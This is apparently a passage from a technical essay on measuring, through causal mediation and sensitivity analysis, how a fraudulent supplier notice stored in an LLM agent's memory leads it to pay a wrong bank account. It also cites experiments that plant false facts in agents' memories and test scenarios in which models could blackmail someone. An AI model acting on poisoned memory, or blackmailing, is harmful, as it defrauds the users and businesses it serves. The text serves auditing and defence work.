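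$M(0)$, the memory a clean notice would have left, therefore has no definite value until the analyst specifies the schedule. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) similarly defines the effect of a conversation with AI relative to the rule that governs the whole sequence of actions. An operator who tests an agent after one update may find that a very different share of the effect passes through memory than one who tests it after fifty.

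The rewrite schedule can also bias a comparison. Suppose the odd account number leads the agent to revise its supplier summary four times, while the clean notice leads to one revision. Replacing the corrupted summary with the clean one changes the account number and removes the damage from three extra rewrites. The swap still measures the notice's full effect through memory, but it overstates the effect of the false number alone.

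The remedy is to run both versions of the notice through the same sequence of updates, with the same batches and model, and to repeat the whole sequence several times. If the extra revisions are part of what the operator wants to measure, a second comparison can leave the agent free to make them. Neither comparison would show what happens under an untested schedule.

Repeated updates also make the timing of the measurement more important. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, use the term *semantic drift* for the gradual distortion of facts through repeated summarising. Drift might remove the incorrect number from memory, which would help, or remove the doubt attached to the number.

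Zhang and colleagues saw a version of the second problem when repeated summarising removed the conditions under which lessons applied. In the household tasks, this misled the agent when two kinds of task differed only in whether it had to clean an object before putting it away. In the same way, summarising could shorten "use the new account once the supplier confirms it" to "use the new account". The researchers used only correct experiences, so their results don't show how often a warning would disappear this way. An operator can find out by saving the summary after every update. The mediator should be the version from just before the payment.

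### Swapping a summary changes more than the error

A summary of a supplier may draw on twenty letters, only one of which is corrupted. If the operator replaces that summary with the one from a clean run, the account number changes, but everything else in the summary may change too.

In the supplier example, the agent that received the corrupted notice made a wrong payment in 55% of runs with the memory the notice had produced and in 12% with clean memory. Suppose the memory is a summary, and the operator corrects only the account number in the corrupted version, which lowers the rate to 20%. The false number accounts for 35 points of the 43-point difference. The other 8 come from the rest of the text, perhaps because the agent made room for the new bank details by dropping a line about phoning the supplier before any change of account.

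Whether to count those 8 points depends on the question. The notice caused the agent to drop the line, so the 8 points are part of the notice's effect through memory, and the swap correctly includes them. But an operator who plans to correct only the number should expect a reduction of 35 points.

Some differences between two summaries are unrelated to the notice, because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. These differences average out over many pairs of runs, but in a single pair they can easily be larger than the difference the notice made.

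Researchers who study how text affects human readers have the same difficulty. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* explains that a text combines many features and interacts with what the reader already believes, so the effect of any one feature is hard to isolate. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) separate the *focal* language, such as a factual inaccuracy, from the rest of a text. They found that describing the rest poorly can bias the estimated effect of the focal language. In the supplier example, an auditor who recorded the account number but not the line about phoning would attribute the effects of both to the number.

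Deleting the whole summary creates a different problem, because having a summary at all can affect the agent. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested agents that learn from raw records of past tasks or from condensed lessons. One system, ReasoningBank, used only condensed lessons, and removing them lowered its success rate on all four groups of web tasks. But when the researchers garbled the lessons or replaced them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols, the success rate barely changed and sometimes rose slightly.

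The agent's success did not fall to the level without any lessons, as it should have if the agent had recognised the symbols as junk and ignored them. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having a block of text in that position rather than from its content. An analyst who deletes a summary and replays the run would attribute this benefit to the summary's content.

The result may not hold for specific false facts, such as a wrong account number. The lessons in these experiments were general advice, which a capable model may not need, but an agent can't guess an account number. When Jiang and colleagues planted specific false facts in an assistant's records, failures rose by 43 points over the control. A summary could also have little effect on task success, which Zhao and colleagues measured, but a large effect on one dangerous action.

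To isolate the false fact, the operator should make the smallest possible edit to the summary and compare it with a control edit of the same summary. Even then, the rest of the summary may reflect the error without repeating it, for instance by describing the supplier as "now banking abroad". The corrected summary may also contradict itself, which could make the agent more careful than an ordinary clean summary would.

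### Summaries that a clean session would never produce

Positivity is much harder to satisfy for a summary than for a single stored fact. A log may contain hundreds of sessions with the correct account number in memory, but two 200-word summaries are almost never identical. Almost every summary therefore occurs only once, after one version of the notice, and the mediation formula has no sessions with the same summary and the other version to average over.

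An auditor can create overlap by describing each summary with a few features and grouping summaries whose features match. Lin and colleagues assess the possible bias in this kind of analysis in terms of *fidelity* and *overlap*. In the supplier example, fidelity is how well the features capture everything in the summary apart from the account number, and overlap is how often summaries with the same features occur both with and without the wrong number. Adding features usually improves fidelity but reduces overlap. For example, ten features might describe the summaries well but leave most groups with only one version of the number.

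Replay does not require matching sessions, because the operator can put any text into memory. But the operator may not learn much about the agent's own summaries from an invented text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in the reasoning that models write before they answer. In their test scenarios, a model could blackmail someone or expose private information. The researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern, and measured whether the final decision changed.

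Sentences written by hand, by other models, or even by the same model in a different run had little effect on the decision. The researchers then let the model continue its own reasoning many times from the chosen point and selected continuations that expressed the same idea. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the harmful behaviour.

The difference was smaller in the text immediately after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, similar shares of handwritten and resampled sentences shifted the model's plan in that text (64.7% and 67.4%), although more of the handwritten ones had no effect (24.5%, compared with 11.4%). Models often seem to have followed the handwritten idea briefly and then returned to their earlier plan.

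The finding about sentences from the same model is the most troubling one for agent memory, because copying a summary from one run to another also moves text the model wrote into a context where it did not arise. A memory swap could therefore understate the effect of memory, just as a hand-edited note could. This is only indirect evidence, since Macar and colleagues edited reasoning in progress, while an agent reading its memory in a new session has no ongoing reasoning for the text to interrupt. The facts that Jiang and colleagues planted also had large effects, which shows that edits to stored records can work.

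An operator can reduce the risk by resampling the summary itself:

1. Restore the agent to the moment just before it writes its summary, with the corrupted notice still in its context.
2. Run the writing step many times and save every summary.
3. Select the summaries that have the property of interest, such as leaving out the new account number.
4. Run the payment session from each selected summary, and from a random sample of those without the property.

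Every summary is then one the agent could have written after that notice. The number of attempts needed depends on how often the property occurs. In Leong's main experiment, GPT-5.6-sol stored a request for verification in 18 of 40 runs and a warning in 2 of 40, so one usable example would take about two attempts for a verification request and twenty for a warning. GPT-5.4 stored a plain directive in all 40 runs, so an operator looking for anything else might need hundreds of attempts.

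Resampled summaries that leave out the number may also be shorter or more cautious, so selecting them can change several features at once, which a small edit avoids. If editing and resampling give similar results, neither method's problem is likely to be serious. If the results differ, the operator should report both.

Resampling also can't put the wrong number in the memory after a clean notice, so the operator has to copy or edit the memory to run that case. The result may mean little in practice, since the agent may notice that its memory and documents disagree.

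### What a judge's mistakes do to the division

Reading thousands of summaries takes too long, so analysts usually use a language model or a keyword search to label each memory as corrupted or not. A modest error rate in these labels can reverse the conclusion of the mediation analysis.

Suppose a corrupted input puts the error into memory in 80% of runs, and a clean input never does. The agent misbehaves in 60% of runs with corrupted memory and 5% of runs with clean memory, whichever input it received. There is no direct effect. The judge never raises a false alarm, but it misses 30% of corrupted memories at random. An auditor who relies on its labels would reason as follows:

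1. After a corrupted input, the rate of misbehaviour is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.49. After a clean input it is 0.05, so the total effect is 0.44. The judge plays no part in this figure, which is correct.
2. After a corrupted input, the judge labels 44% of memories clean. They consist of the 20% that really are clean and the 24% (0.80 × 0.30) that it missed.
3. Within this group, the rate of misbehaviour is (0.24 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.05) / 0.44 = 0.35. With correct labels it would be 0.05.
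4. After a clean input, the judge labels every memory clean. The mediation formula therefore takes 0.35 as the rate for a corrupted input with clean memory.
5. The apparent direct effect is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30, and the apparent effect through memory is 0.49 − 0.35 = 0.14.

The auditor concludes that 0.30 of the 0.44, or 68%, bypassed memory, but all 0.44 passed through memory. An operator who believed the auditor's conclusion would search the folder and the mailbox for a route that doesn't exist.

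Most of the harm in the "clean" group comes from corrupted memories that the judge missed. The auditor sees a corrupted input, an apparently clean memory and frequent misbehaviour, so the direct route seems to be the only explanation.

If $p$ is the share of corrupted inputs that reach memory and $r$ is the judge's miss rate, the share of the effect that the auditor wrongly calls direct is

$\frac{r}{1 - p(1 - r)}$

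This holds whenever there is no direct effect, the judge raises no false alarms and its misses are random, because the rates of misbehaviour then cancel out.

| Judge's miss rate | Error reaches memory in 50% of runs | In 80% | In 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 51% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| 30% | 46% | 68% | 90% |

The mistake grows as storage becomes more reliable, because fewer memories are truly clean and the corrupted ones the judge misses make up a larger share of those it labels clean. A judge that is right 95% of the time can therefore make half of the effect look direct in the systems where memory is most dangerous. False alarms bias the estimate in the same direction. If the judge caught every corrupted memory but flagged 10% of clean ones, about 12% of the effect would look direct in the original example.

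The misses may not be random, either. A judge that looks for suspicious language will easily find a memory containing a warning, but it may miss one that reads like an ordinary business note. Leong's results suggest that agents are more likely to act on plain notes. Suppose the missed memories lead to misbehaviour 90% of the time and the detected ones 47%, which leaves the average at 60%. The apparent direct effect is then 0.46, which is more than the total effect, so memory seems to prevent a little misbehaviour. If the judge instead missed mostly harmless memories, which led to misbehaviour 10% of the time, the apparent direct effect would be only 0.03.

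Keyword searches can also miss a notice's influence. A search for the account number will not find a summary that says "use the details in the March notice". In a subtler example, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and collected reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, gave the model longer and longer portions of this reasoning, and let it finish 100 times from each point. The more of the reasoning it received, the more often it chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The reasoning carried the hint's influence without stating it, and a supplier summary could likewise carry a notice's influence without containing the account number or any recognisable false claim.

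Embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers, can fail in the opposite way. Two summaries that differ in one digit of an account number will usually have nearly identical embeddings, though only one leads to a wrong payment.

An accurate label can also measure the wrong thing. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) distinguishes between the property a writer intends, the property a reader perceives, and the label a classifier or word list assigns. In an agent, the reader is the model in the payment session, which no longer has the conversation that explained the note. The model may have written "new account, see notice" as a reminder to check, then read it three weeks later as an instruction.

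### Separate aspects or one representation

Social scientists have tried to analyse text as a mediator without reducing it to a single label. *Text as Causal Mediators* (2021) proposes a design for observational data that treats different aspects of language as separate mediators. Its case study concerns whether US Supreme Court justices interrupt female advocates more often than male ones, and how much of any difference is mediated by how the advocates speak.

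For a supplier summary, the aspects could be the account number, how certain the text sounds and whether it asks for confirmation. This split is useful to an operator because each aspect would call for a different repair. But the design requires that the aspects not influence one another, given the input and the background facts. This condition would often fail, because the agent is likely to ask for confirmation when the number looks odd. In a replay, the operator can set the number and the request independently and measure their interaction. An auditor who has only logs would do better to treat the two as one joint mediator.

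The alternative is to train a model to turn each summary into a *learned representation*, a list of numbers that keeps whatever helps to predict the agent's action. The auditor then doesn't have to guess which aspects matter. However, a representation detailed enough to capture the wrong account number will often reveal which notice the agent received. Corrupted and clean sessions then have no representations in common, and positivity fails. If the training removes that information to restore the overlap, it may also remove the wrong account number. The result is also hard to act on, because an operator who learns that component 14 carried the effect still doesn't know what to edit.

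Replay with the full text makes both choices unnecessary for the main comparison. In the example with the faulty judge, an operator who copied real clean memories into runs with the corrupted input would find misbehaviour in 5% of those runs and correctly conclude, without classifying any memories, that there is no direct effect. The operator may still need a judge to score the outcome, but can usually check the recipient of an email or a payment directly. Labels are still needed to find out which part of the summary was responsible. People should then read a random sample of the texts, including those the judge labelled clean, to estimate how many errors it misses.

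### Keeping the records behind the summary

Several of these difficulties would be smaller if the agent's operator kept the raw records that the model summarized. After a wrong payment, the operator could correct the notice, rerun every update in the original order, and get a reasonable substitute for the memory that a clean notice would have left.

The rebuilt summary is an imperfect substitute because the later records were made after the notice was corrupted. If the wrong number led the user to ask about the supplier's new bank, that question will still be in the records and will enter the rebuilt summary. The rebuilt summary therefore lacks what the agent took directly from the corrupted notice but keeps what arrived through later conversations. The operator could rerun those conversations too, but would then need a simulated user. The model that wrote the original summaries must also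 still be available, and the operator needs several rebuilds to average out chance differences.

Raw records may make the agent itself more reliable. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, giving the agent its raw records was competitive with the summarising methods they tested. When a model could choose between keeping, deleting and summarising its records, it kept most of them unchanged, and it generally solved more puzzles than when the researchers forced it to summarise. Summarising sometimes did better, as on a set of app-based tasks where Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 74% of the time with one summarising method and at most 70% with raw records. Raw records also keep growing, so an agent in long use will eventually have to condense or discard some of them.

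The advantage is less clear for safety. Zhao and colleagues found that agents depended strongly on raw records and much less on the content of condensed ones, so a malicious text may well have more influence if the agent can reread it in full. An archive that the agent can search also gives the notice another way to affect the payment, as the document collection did in Leong's experiments. The operator should therefore be able to read an archive kept for investigations, but the agent should not.

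Lam and colleagues propose that the system check each new summary against the original records before saving it. This should catch a summary that distorts a correct notice, but it would not catch a faithful summary of a false notice. Their framework is a conceptual design, so how much drift it would prevent in practice is unknown.

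## Testing how far hidden confounding and mismeasurement could change the result

An auditor who has only logs cannot rule out an unrecorded influence on both what the agent stored and what it paid. A sensitivity analysis can show how strong that influence would have to be to change the conclusion, but not whether it exists. Imai and colleagues proved that in linear models, the data are compatible with a mediated effect of any size unless the analyst assumes something about hidden confounding, even when the input is randomised.

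The payment-heavy sessions from the earlier example make a good test case because we know the stored note has no effect. An auditor with no record of the workload would still estimate the mixed rate at 16% instead of 25% and attribute 9 of the 23 points of harm to memory. A useful method should show that a hidden cause as strong as the workload could produce all 9 points.

### One hidden workload, four methods

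Imai and colleagues start from the two regressions given earlier, where $e_1$ is the error in predicting memory and $e_2$ the error in predicting the payment. Their sensitivity parameter is the correlation $\rho = \text{Corr}(e_1, e_2)$, which is positive if a hidden cause makes both storing the number and paying a wrong account more likely. The auditor also regresses the payment on the notice alone, which leaves an error $e_3$, and calculates $\tilde\rho = \text{Corr}(e_1, e_3)$ from the logs. The mediated effect is then

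$\alpha \, \frac{\sigma_3}{\sigma_1} \left\{ \tilde\rho - \rho \sqrt{\frac{1-\tilde\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}} \right\}$

where $\alpha$ is the effect of the notice on memory, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_3$ are the standard deviations of $e_1$ and $e_3$. The effect is zero exactly when $\rho = \tilde\rho$. If half of all sessions followed each notice, $\tilde\rho$ is 0.20 in the test case. The formula gives 9 points at $\rho = 0$, 4.5 points at 0.10 and zero at 0.20, which is the correlation the workload really creates.

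The linear model can make a result look more robust than it is. In the experiment on news reports about a Klan rally, the conclusion about the direction of the mediated effect held unless $\rho$ fell below −0.68. Imai and colleagues then reduced the measures to high and low values and repeated the analysis without the linear model. This time, a difference of about 2 percentage points in the mix of people with high and low mediator values was enough to put the direction in doubt. The two parameters aren't directly comparable, but much of the apparent robustness seems to have come from the linear model.

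VanderWeele published bias formulas in 2010 that work directly with the hidden cause. If $U$ is a yes-or-no hidden cause, and leaving out the background $X$, the error in the estimated rate for a corrupted notice with clean memory is

$\sum_m \gamma_m \, \delta_m \, P(M=m \mid A=0)$

$\gamma_m = E[Y \mid A=1, m, U=1] - E[Y \mid A=1, m, U=0]$

$\delta_m = P(U=1 \mid A=1, m) - P(U=1 \mid A=0, m)$

In the test case, the workload raises wrong payments from 10% to 40%, so $\gamma$ is 0.30. Payment-heavy sessions make up 20% of the sessions where the agent read the corrupted notice but didn't store the number, and 50% of those where it read a clean notice, so $\delta$ is −0.30. The error is the product of the two, −9 percentage points, so the estimated 16% should be 25%. This method is limited because the auditor must guess both quantities for every memory state.

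To avoid so many guesses, Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, use only two ratios and combine them into a bounding factor:

$RR_{UY} = \max_m \frac{\max_u P(Y=1 \mid A=1, m, u)}{\min_u P(Y=1 \mid A=1, m, u)}$

$RR_{AU} = \max_m \max_u \frac{P(u \mid A=1, m)}{P(u \mid A=0, m)}$

$BF = \frac{RR_{AU} \times RR_{UY}}{RR_{AU} + RR_{UY} - 1}$

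The true direct effect, expressed as a risk ratio, is at least the estimated one divided by $BF$. The true mediated effect is at most the estimated one times $BF$.

The second ratio compares how common the hidden cause is after clean and corrupted notices, among sessions with the same memory. It does not measure the association between the hidden cause and memory. The ratio can differ from 1 even if the notices are assigned at random, because every session may keep a clean memory after a clean notice, while only unusual sessions do after a corrupted one.

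These bounds limit only how large the mediated effect could be, but an auditor who blames memory needs to know how small it could be. *Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding* (Sjölander and Waernbaum, 2024) provides that lower bound for yes-or-no mediators. It inverts the second ratio, putting $P(u \mid A=0, m)$ in the numerator, and shows that the mixed rate is at most the estimated rate times the new bounding factor. In the test case, the ratios are 0.40/0.10 = 4 and 0.50/0.20 = 2.5, which give a factor of 1.82, so the mixed rate could be as high as 29%. This exceeds the 25% overall rate after a corrupted notice, so the analysis correctly concludes that memory may have had no effect.

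The newest method works in percentage points instead of ratios. Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, bound the difference $\Delta$ between the rate among sessions that ended up with memory $m$ and the rate if all sessions after that notice had memory $m$:

$|\Delta| \le \sqrt{v\chi} \le \sqrt{v(k-1)}$

Here $v$ is the variance in the rate of wrong payments that the hidden cause produces. The ratio $h$ is how common a value of the hidden cause is in sessions with memory $m$, divided by how common it is in all sessions after the same notice. The largest value of $h$ is $k$, and $\chi$ is the average of $(h-1)^2$. For the workload, $v$ is 0.0225 and $\chi$ is 0.36, which gives exactly 9 points. An auditor who could only guess that $k$ is 1.6 would get a looser bound of 11.6 points.

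| Method | Yes-or-no outcome | Interacting routes | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation $\rho$ | With a probit model | With an extra term in the model | A correct regression model |
| Bias formulas | Yes | Yes | Two guesses for each memory state |
| Ratio bounds | Yes | Yes | Two ratios; the lower limit on the mediated effect also needs a yes-or-no mediator |
| Bounds in percentage points | Yes | Yes | A randomised notice, and guesses for each memory state |

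For wrong payments, the ratio bounds are the easiest to defend, because they need neither a regression model nor any assumption about interaction.

As given here, all four methods assume that the hidden cause existed before the notice arrived and that nothing hidden influenced which notice arrived. A scratch note or a supplier's reply written after the notice breaks the first assumption. VanderWeele developed a separate technique for confounders that the treatment itself changes. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives bounds for cases where the second assumption fails because a hidden cause affects the treatment and the outcome but not the mediator.

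### An E-value for the supplier's payments

Suppose an auditor's logs produce the rates from the supplier example. The agent pays a wrong account in 55% of sessions after a corrupted notice, and the estimated rate with clean memory is 12%. The mediated risk ratio is 0.55/0.12 = 4.58. Smith and VanderWeele's *mediational E-value*, introduced in 2019, is the smallest value that both sensitivity ratios must reach, if they are equal, before a hidden cause could explain the whole mediated effect:

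$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)} = 4.58 + \sqrt{4.58 \times 3.58} = 8.6$

For the first ratio, wrong payments among sessions with a corrupted notice and clean memory would have to be 8.6 times as frequent under one value of the hidden cause as under another. For the second, some value of the hidden cause would have to be 8.6 times as common after clean notices as in the sessions where a corrupted notice left memory clean. One ratio can be smaller if the other is larger, but neither can be below 4.58.

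A rival explanation could be that some offices have a standing instruction to use the latest bank details in the folder. Suppose 82% of offices have this instruction, and the agent stores the wrong number after 80% of corrupted notices. Every session that stored the wrong number had the instruction, compared with 9% of those that didn't. After a corrupted notice, the agent pays a wrong account 66% of the time with the instruction and 7% without it, whatever its memory contains. These figures reproduce the 55% and the 12% even though memory has no effect. Both ratios are about 9.5 before rounding. They exceed the E-value of 8.6 because the E-value is the minimum needed to explain away the result, and reaching it is not always enough.

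An instruction like that is plausible, so the auditor should read the system prompts before relying on the 8.6. If the hidden cause were as strong as the workload in the test case, a known confounder with a bounding factor of 1.82, the mixed rate could be at most 22%, and memory would still account for at least 33 points.

Sampling error weakens the result further. If the logs contain 500 sessions after a corrupted notice, and 12 of the 100 with clean memory ended in a wrong payment, the 95% interval for the risk ratio is about 2.7 to 7.7. The E-value for the lower limit is 4.9, and the auditor should report it beside the 8.6 for the point estimate.

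The E-value also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. For correct payments, the risk ratio is 0.88/0.45 = 1.96 and the E-value is 3.3. Both E-values are valid because they refer to different risk ratios, but each would give readers a very different impression if reported alone. Putting an odds ratio into the formula would be a mistake here, because Ding and VanderWeele allow that only for rare outcomes. It would raise the E-value to 17.

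### How readers misjudge E-values

The E-value is calculated from the risk ratio alone, so it contains no information about any actual confounder. A risk ratio of 1.1 always gives an E-value of 1.43, and a ratio of 2 always gives 3.41 (*Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference*, 2018). Researchers still often present a large E-value as evidence of robustness.

Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, tested this practice on the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They treated 14 recorded characteristics as the complete set of confounders for the effect of painkillers on later psychiatric diagnoses. Hiding all 14 raised the risk ratio from 1.15 to 1.24, a bias of only 7%, and the E-value was 1.79. But the true sensitivity ratios for the hidden set were at least 9.93 and 261.

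The ratios were so large because $U$ stands for all the hidden causes together, and each ratio compares their most extreme combinations. A large E-value therefore gives false reassurance, since ordinary confounders can together easily exceed it. If four hidden features of an office each double the rate of wrong payments, offices with all four have 16 times the rate of offices with none, well above 8.6. A small E-value can also cause false alarm, because the bias may be very small even when the sensitivity ratios are far above the E-value.

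A modest E-value can cause false alarm even when the data rule out hidden confounding as the explanation for an effect. In one of Sjölander and Waernbaum's examples, the E-value for a direct effect is only 2.13, but the treated group's mixed rate must be at least 59% whatever the confounding. The untreated rate is 54%, so hidden confounding could not explain the effect away.

A confounder that recurs can explain away a result with less strength at each time point. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) studied a risk ratio of 1.73 for a treatment given at two time points. To explain it away, a confounder acting at only one of them needed ratios of 2.85, while one acting at both needed only 1.96. The method is for total effects, but if the bounding factors multiplied in the same way for a memory that the agent rewrites over ten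 sessions, ratios of about 1.6 in each session could explain away the supplier result.

Published wording tends to be stronger than the mathematics supports. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities in physical health* (2023) reports that a confounder associated with both the mediators and health by ratios of 1.92 "would completely explain away" an indirect effect. The theorem proves only that a weaker confounder could not explain it away, and the second ratio in the theorem isn't an association with the mediator. For the supplier, an accurate sentence would be: "To explain away the mediated effect, hidden causes would together need ratios of at least 8.6 on both measures, or a higher ratio on one if the other is lower."

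### Bounds without the cross-world assumption

Cross-world independence needs its own check. Without it, the auditor knows how often each memory state follows a clean notice, $q_m = P(M(0)=m)$, and how often the agent would pay a wrong account with the corrupted notice and that memory, $r_m = P(Y(1,m)=1)$, but not how often the two coincide. Elementary limits on joint probabilities give

$\sum_m \max(0,\, r_m + q_m - 1) \;\le\; E[Y(1,M(0))] \;\le\; \sum_m \min(r_m,\, q_m)$

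This is how Robins and Richardson's approach gives the range of 0% to 40% in the plug-in example.

In the supplier example, suppose a clean notice leaves the correct number in memory 90% of the time and an empty memory 10% of the time. With the corrupted notice in the folder, the agent pays a wrong account in 10% of sessions with the correct number and 30% of sessions with an empty memory. The mediation formula gives a wrong-payment rate of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. The bounds on that rate are 0% and 20%, so memory accounts for between 35 and 55 points. Even at 35 points, most of the 53-point harm still passed through memory.

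An auditor could avoid this problem by recording only whether memory contains the wrong number, but consistency would then fail because that label doesn't distinguish an empty memory from a correct note. Cross-world independence would hold automatically, since memory never contains the wrong number after a clean notice and $M(0)$ therefore never varies.

If we also drop the assumption of no ordinary confounding, the data barely constrain the mediated effect. With the wrong number stored after 80% of corrupted notices, the mixed rate could be anywhere from 2% to 82%, and the mediated effect anywhere from −27 to +53 points. Imai and colleagues show that such assumption-free bounds always include zero when the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no variables.

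Ding and VanderWeele's bounds also apply to interventional effects, which don't need cross-world independence but remain open to Miles's objection.

### Correcting for a judge's missed memories

Mismeasurement, like hidden confounding, can bias a log study. As the previous section showed, a judge that misses 30% of corrupted memories can make 68% of an effect that runs entirely through memory look direct. An auditor who knows the miss rate can correct this bias.

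Correcting for a badly measured mediator usually requires *validation data*, a sample in which the auditor knows both the label and the true value. Fulcher, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2018), in *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding and mediator measurement error*, developed an estimator that doesn't need validation data. It assumes that the error averages zero and is unrelated to the mediator's true value, that certain interactions are absent, and that the treatment changes the mediator's variance. A yes-or-no label violates the first assumption because a judge can only err by labelling a corrupted memory clean or a clean one corrupted, so the error depends on the true value.

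For such labels, a simple correction works if the judge's errors are unrelated to what the agent later does. Let $J = 1$ mean that the judge labelled the memory corrupted, and let $s$ be the share of corrupted memories it catches. The rate of misbehaviour with a corrupted input and truly clean memory is

$\frac{s \, P(Y=1 \mid A=1) - P(Y=1, J=1 \mid A=1)}{s - P(J=1 \mid A=1)}$

The false-alarm rate cancels out of this expression, although the auditor still needs it to work out how often a clean input leaves clean memory. In the earlier example it was zero. The agent misbehaved in 49% of runs after a corrupted input, the judge flagged 56% of their memories, and 33.6% of the runs were both flagged and harmful. The estimates depend on the assumed miss rate, $1-s$:

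| Assumed miss rate | Misbehaviour with clean memory | Direct effect | Effect through memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 30 points | 14 points |
| 10% | 31% | 26 points | 18 points |
| 20% | 23% | 18 points | 26 points |
| 25% | 17% | 12 points | 32 points |
| 30% (true value) | 5% | 0 points | 44 points |

As the assumed miss rate rises, the estimate changes slowly at first and then very fast. Above 31%, the corrected rate becomes negative, so under these assumptions a higher miss rate is inconsistent with the logs.

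Because of this steepness, a small validation sample isn't enough. If people read 100 corrupted memories and found that the judge had missed 30, the 95% interval for the miss rate would run from about 22% to 40%. At 22%, the effect through memory is 28 points instead of 44. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would require people to read about 2,000 corrupted memories, and copying clean memories into new runs may well be less work.

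The sample should come from the same logs, and the readers should estimate error rates separately for runs that ended in misbehaviour and runs that didn't. If the rates differ, using a single miss rate will give the wrong correction.

### Varying the choices in a replay

An operator who sets the memory directly doesn't need a sensitivity analysis for hidden causes of memory and action, but the result can still depend on arbitrary choices in the experiment. The operator can measure that dependence by repeating the four-run comparison with other reasonable choices, listed in advance:

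| Choice | Versions to try |
|---|---|
| Replacement memory | Clean memories from four separate runs |
| Judge | Two models from different developers, plus people reading a sample |
| Sampling settings | The default temperature and zero, each with many seeds |
| Prompt | Five wordings of the payment request, some asking the agent to check the details |

Changing the judge takes little extra work, because a new judge can rescore finished runs. Xiao and colleagues did this, and memory remained the stronger route. The prompt should be varied the most, since changing the user's request was enough to reverse GPT-5.4's behaviour in Leong's experiments. The estimate for an edit that corrects only the account number should be reported separately from the range.

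Four memories, two temperatures and five prompts make 40 settings. With four cells per setting and 100 runs per cell, the plan requires 16,000 payment sessions. Changing one choice at a time from a baseline would add 8 settings instead of 39, but it couldn't show whether a prompt matters only at one temperature, for example.

Sampling error alone will spread out the 40 estimates, even if the choices make no difference. If the effect through memory were 43 points in every setting, the lowest and highest estimates would still be about 26 points apart with 100 runs per cell, or 8 points with 1,000. The operator should therefore publish this expected gap next to the observed range. Subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the 40 estimates gives a rough estimate of how much the effect really varies between settings.

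The report should give the baseline estimate, the lowest and highest estimates, and the settings that produced each. This range covers only the versions the operator chose to try, so it is not a confidence interval. If most of the variation comes from the prompt, a separate estimate for each kind of request is more useful than an average, since the operator can find out which requests users make.

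## Tracing a single incident to a memory entry

After one wrong payment, an operator wants to know whether a particular entry in the agent's memory caused it. The entry's average effect isn't enough to show this. Suppose that, with no confounding, the agent pays a wrong account in 55% of runs when its memory contains a note and in 10% when it doesn't. The note raises the rate by 45 percentage points, but some of the runs with the note that ended in a wrong payment would have done so without it.

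The same averages can also come from very different offices. In half of them, the note may have no effect, because the agent takes account numbers from the folder and gets them wrong 20% of the time with or without the note. In the other half, the agent may pay a wrong account 90% of the time with the note and never without it. The averages are again 55% and 10%, but the note causes none of the wrong payments in the first half and all of those in the second.

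### The probability that the note was necessary

The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the harm would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both the cause and the harm occurred. In the notation of this example,

$PN = P(Y_0 = 0 \mid D = 1, Y = 1)$

where $D = 1$ means that the note is in memory and $Y_0$ is the outcome without it. Nobody can observe this directly, because the agent either had the note in that session or didn't. But Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that the two rates limit it when there is no confounding. With $p_1$ for the rate of wrong payments with the note and $p_0$ for the rate without it,

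$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1}$

For rates of 55% and 10%, the lower limit is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and the upper limit is 1.

An example with 100 sessions, each run both with and without the note, shows where the limits come from. The agent pays a wrong account in 55 sessions with the note and in 10 without it. If those 10 are all among the 55, the note was necessary in the other 45, which is 82% of the 55. If none of them are, the note was necessary in all 55, but it also prevented a wrong payment in 10 other sessions. If the two outcomes are unrelated, the note was necessary in 90% of the 55. Replay measures only the two rates, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. An operator who assumes that the note never prevents a wrong payment can take 0.82 as the exact value.

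The lower limit depends only on the ratio of the two rates, here 5.5. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a ratio above 2 before holding someone responsible, which they consider a conservative reading of "more probable than not". A ratio above 2 guarantees that the probability of necessity is above 50%, but the probability can also exceed 50% when the ratio is lower.

The answer also depends on whether "without the note" means deleting the note or replacing it with a correct one. In the earlier supplier example, the agent paid a wrong account in 55% of runs with the bad note, 30% with the note deleted and 12% with a correct note. The probability that the bad note was necessary for a wrong payment is therefore at least 45% compared with deletion, and at least 78% compared with a correct note.

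Confounding can make the note look more necessary than it was. Suppose the 55% and 10% come from logs in which half of the sessions had the note, and those sessions were riskier anyway. Without the note, 25% of them would still have ended in a wrong payment. An operator who measures this by replay can use Tian and Pearl's formula for combining logs with experiments:

$PN \ge \frac{P(Y=1) - P(Y_0=1)}{P(D=1, Y=1)} = \frac{0.325 - 0.175}{0.275} = 0.55$

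The guaranteed minimum falls from 82% to 55%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how partial knowledge of the causal graph can narrow such limits further.

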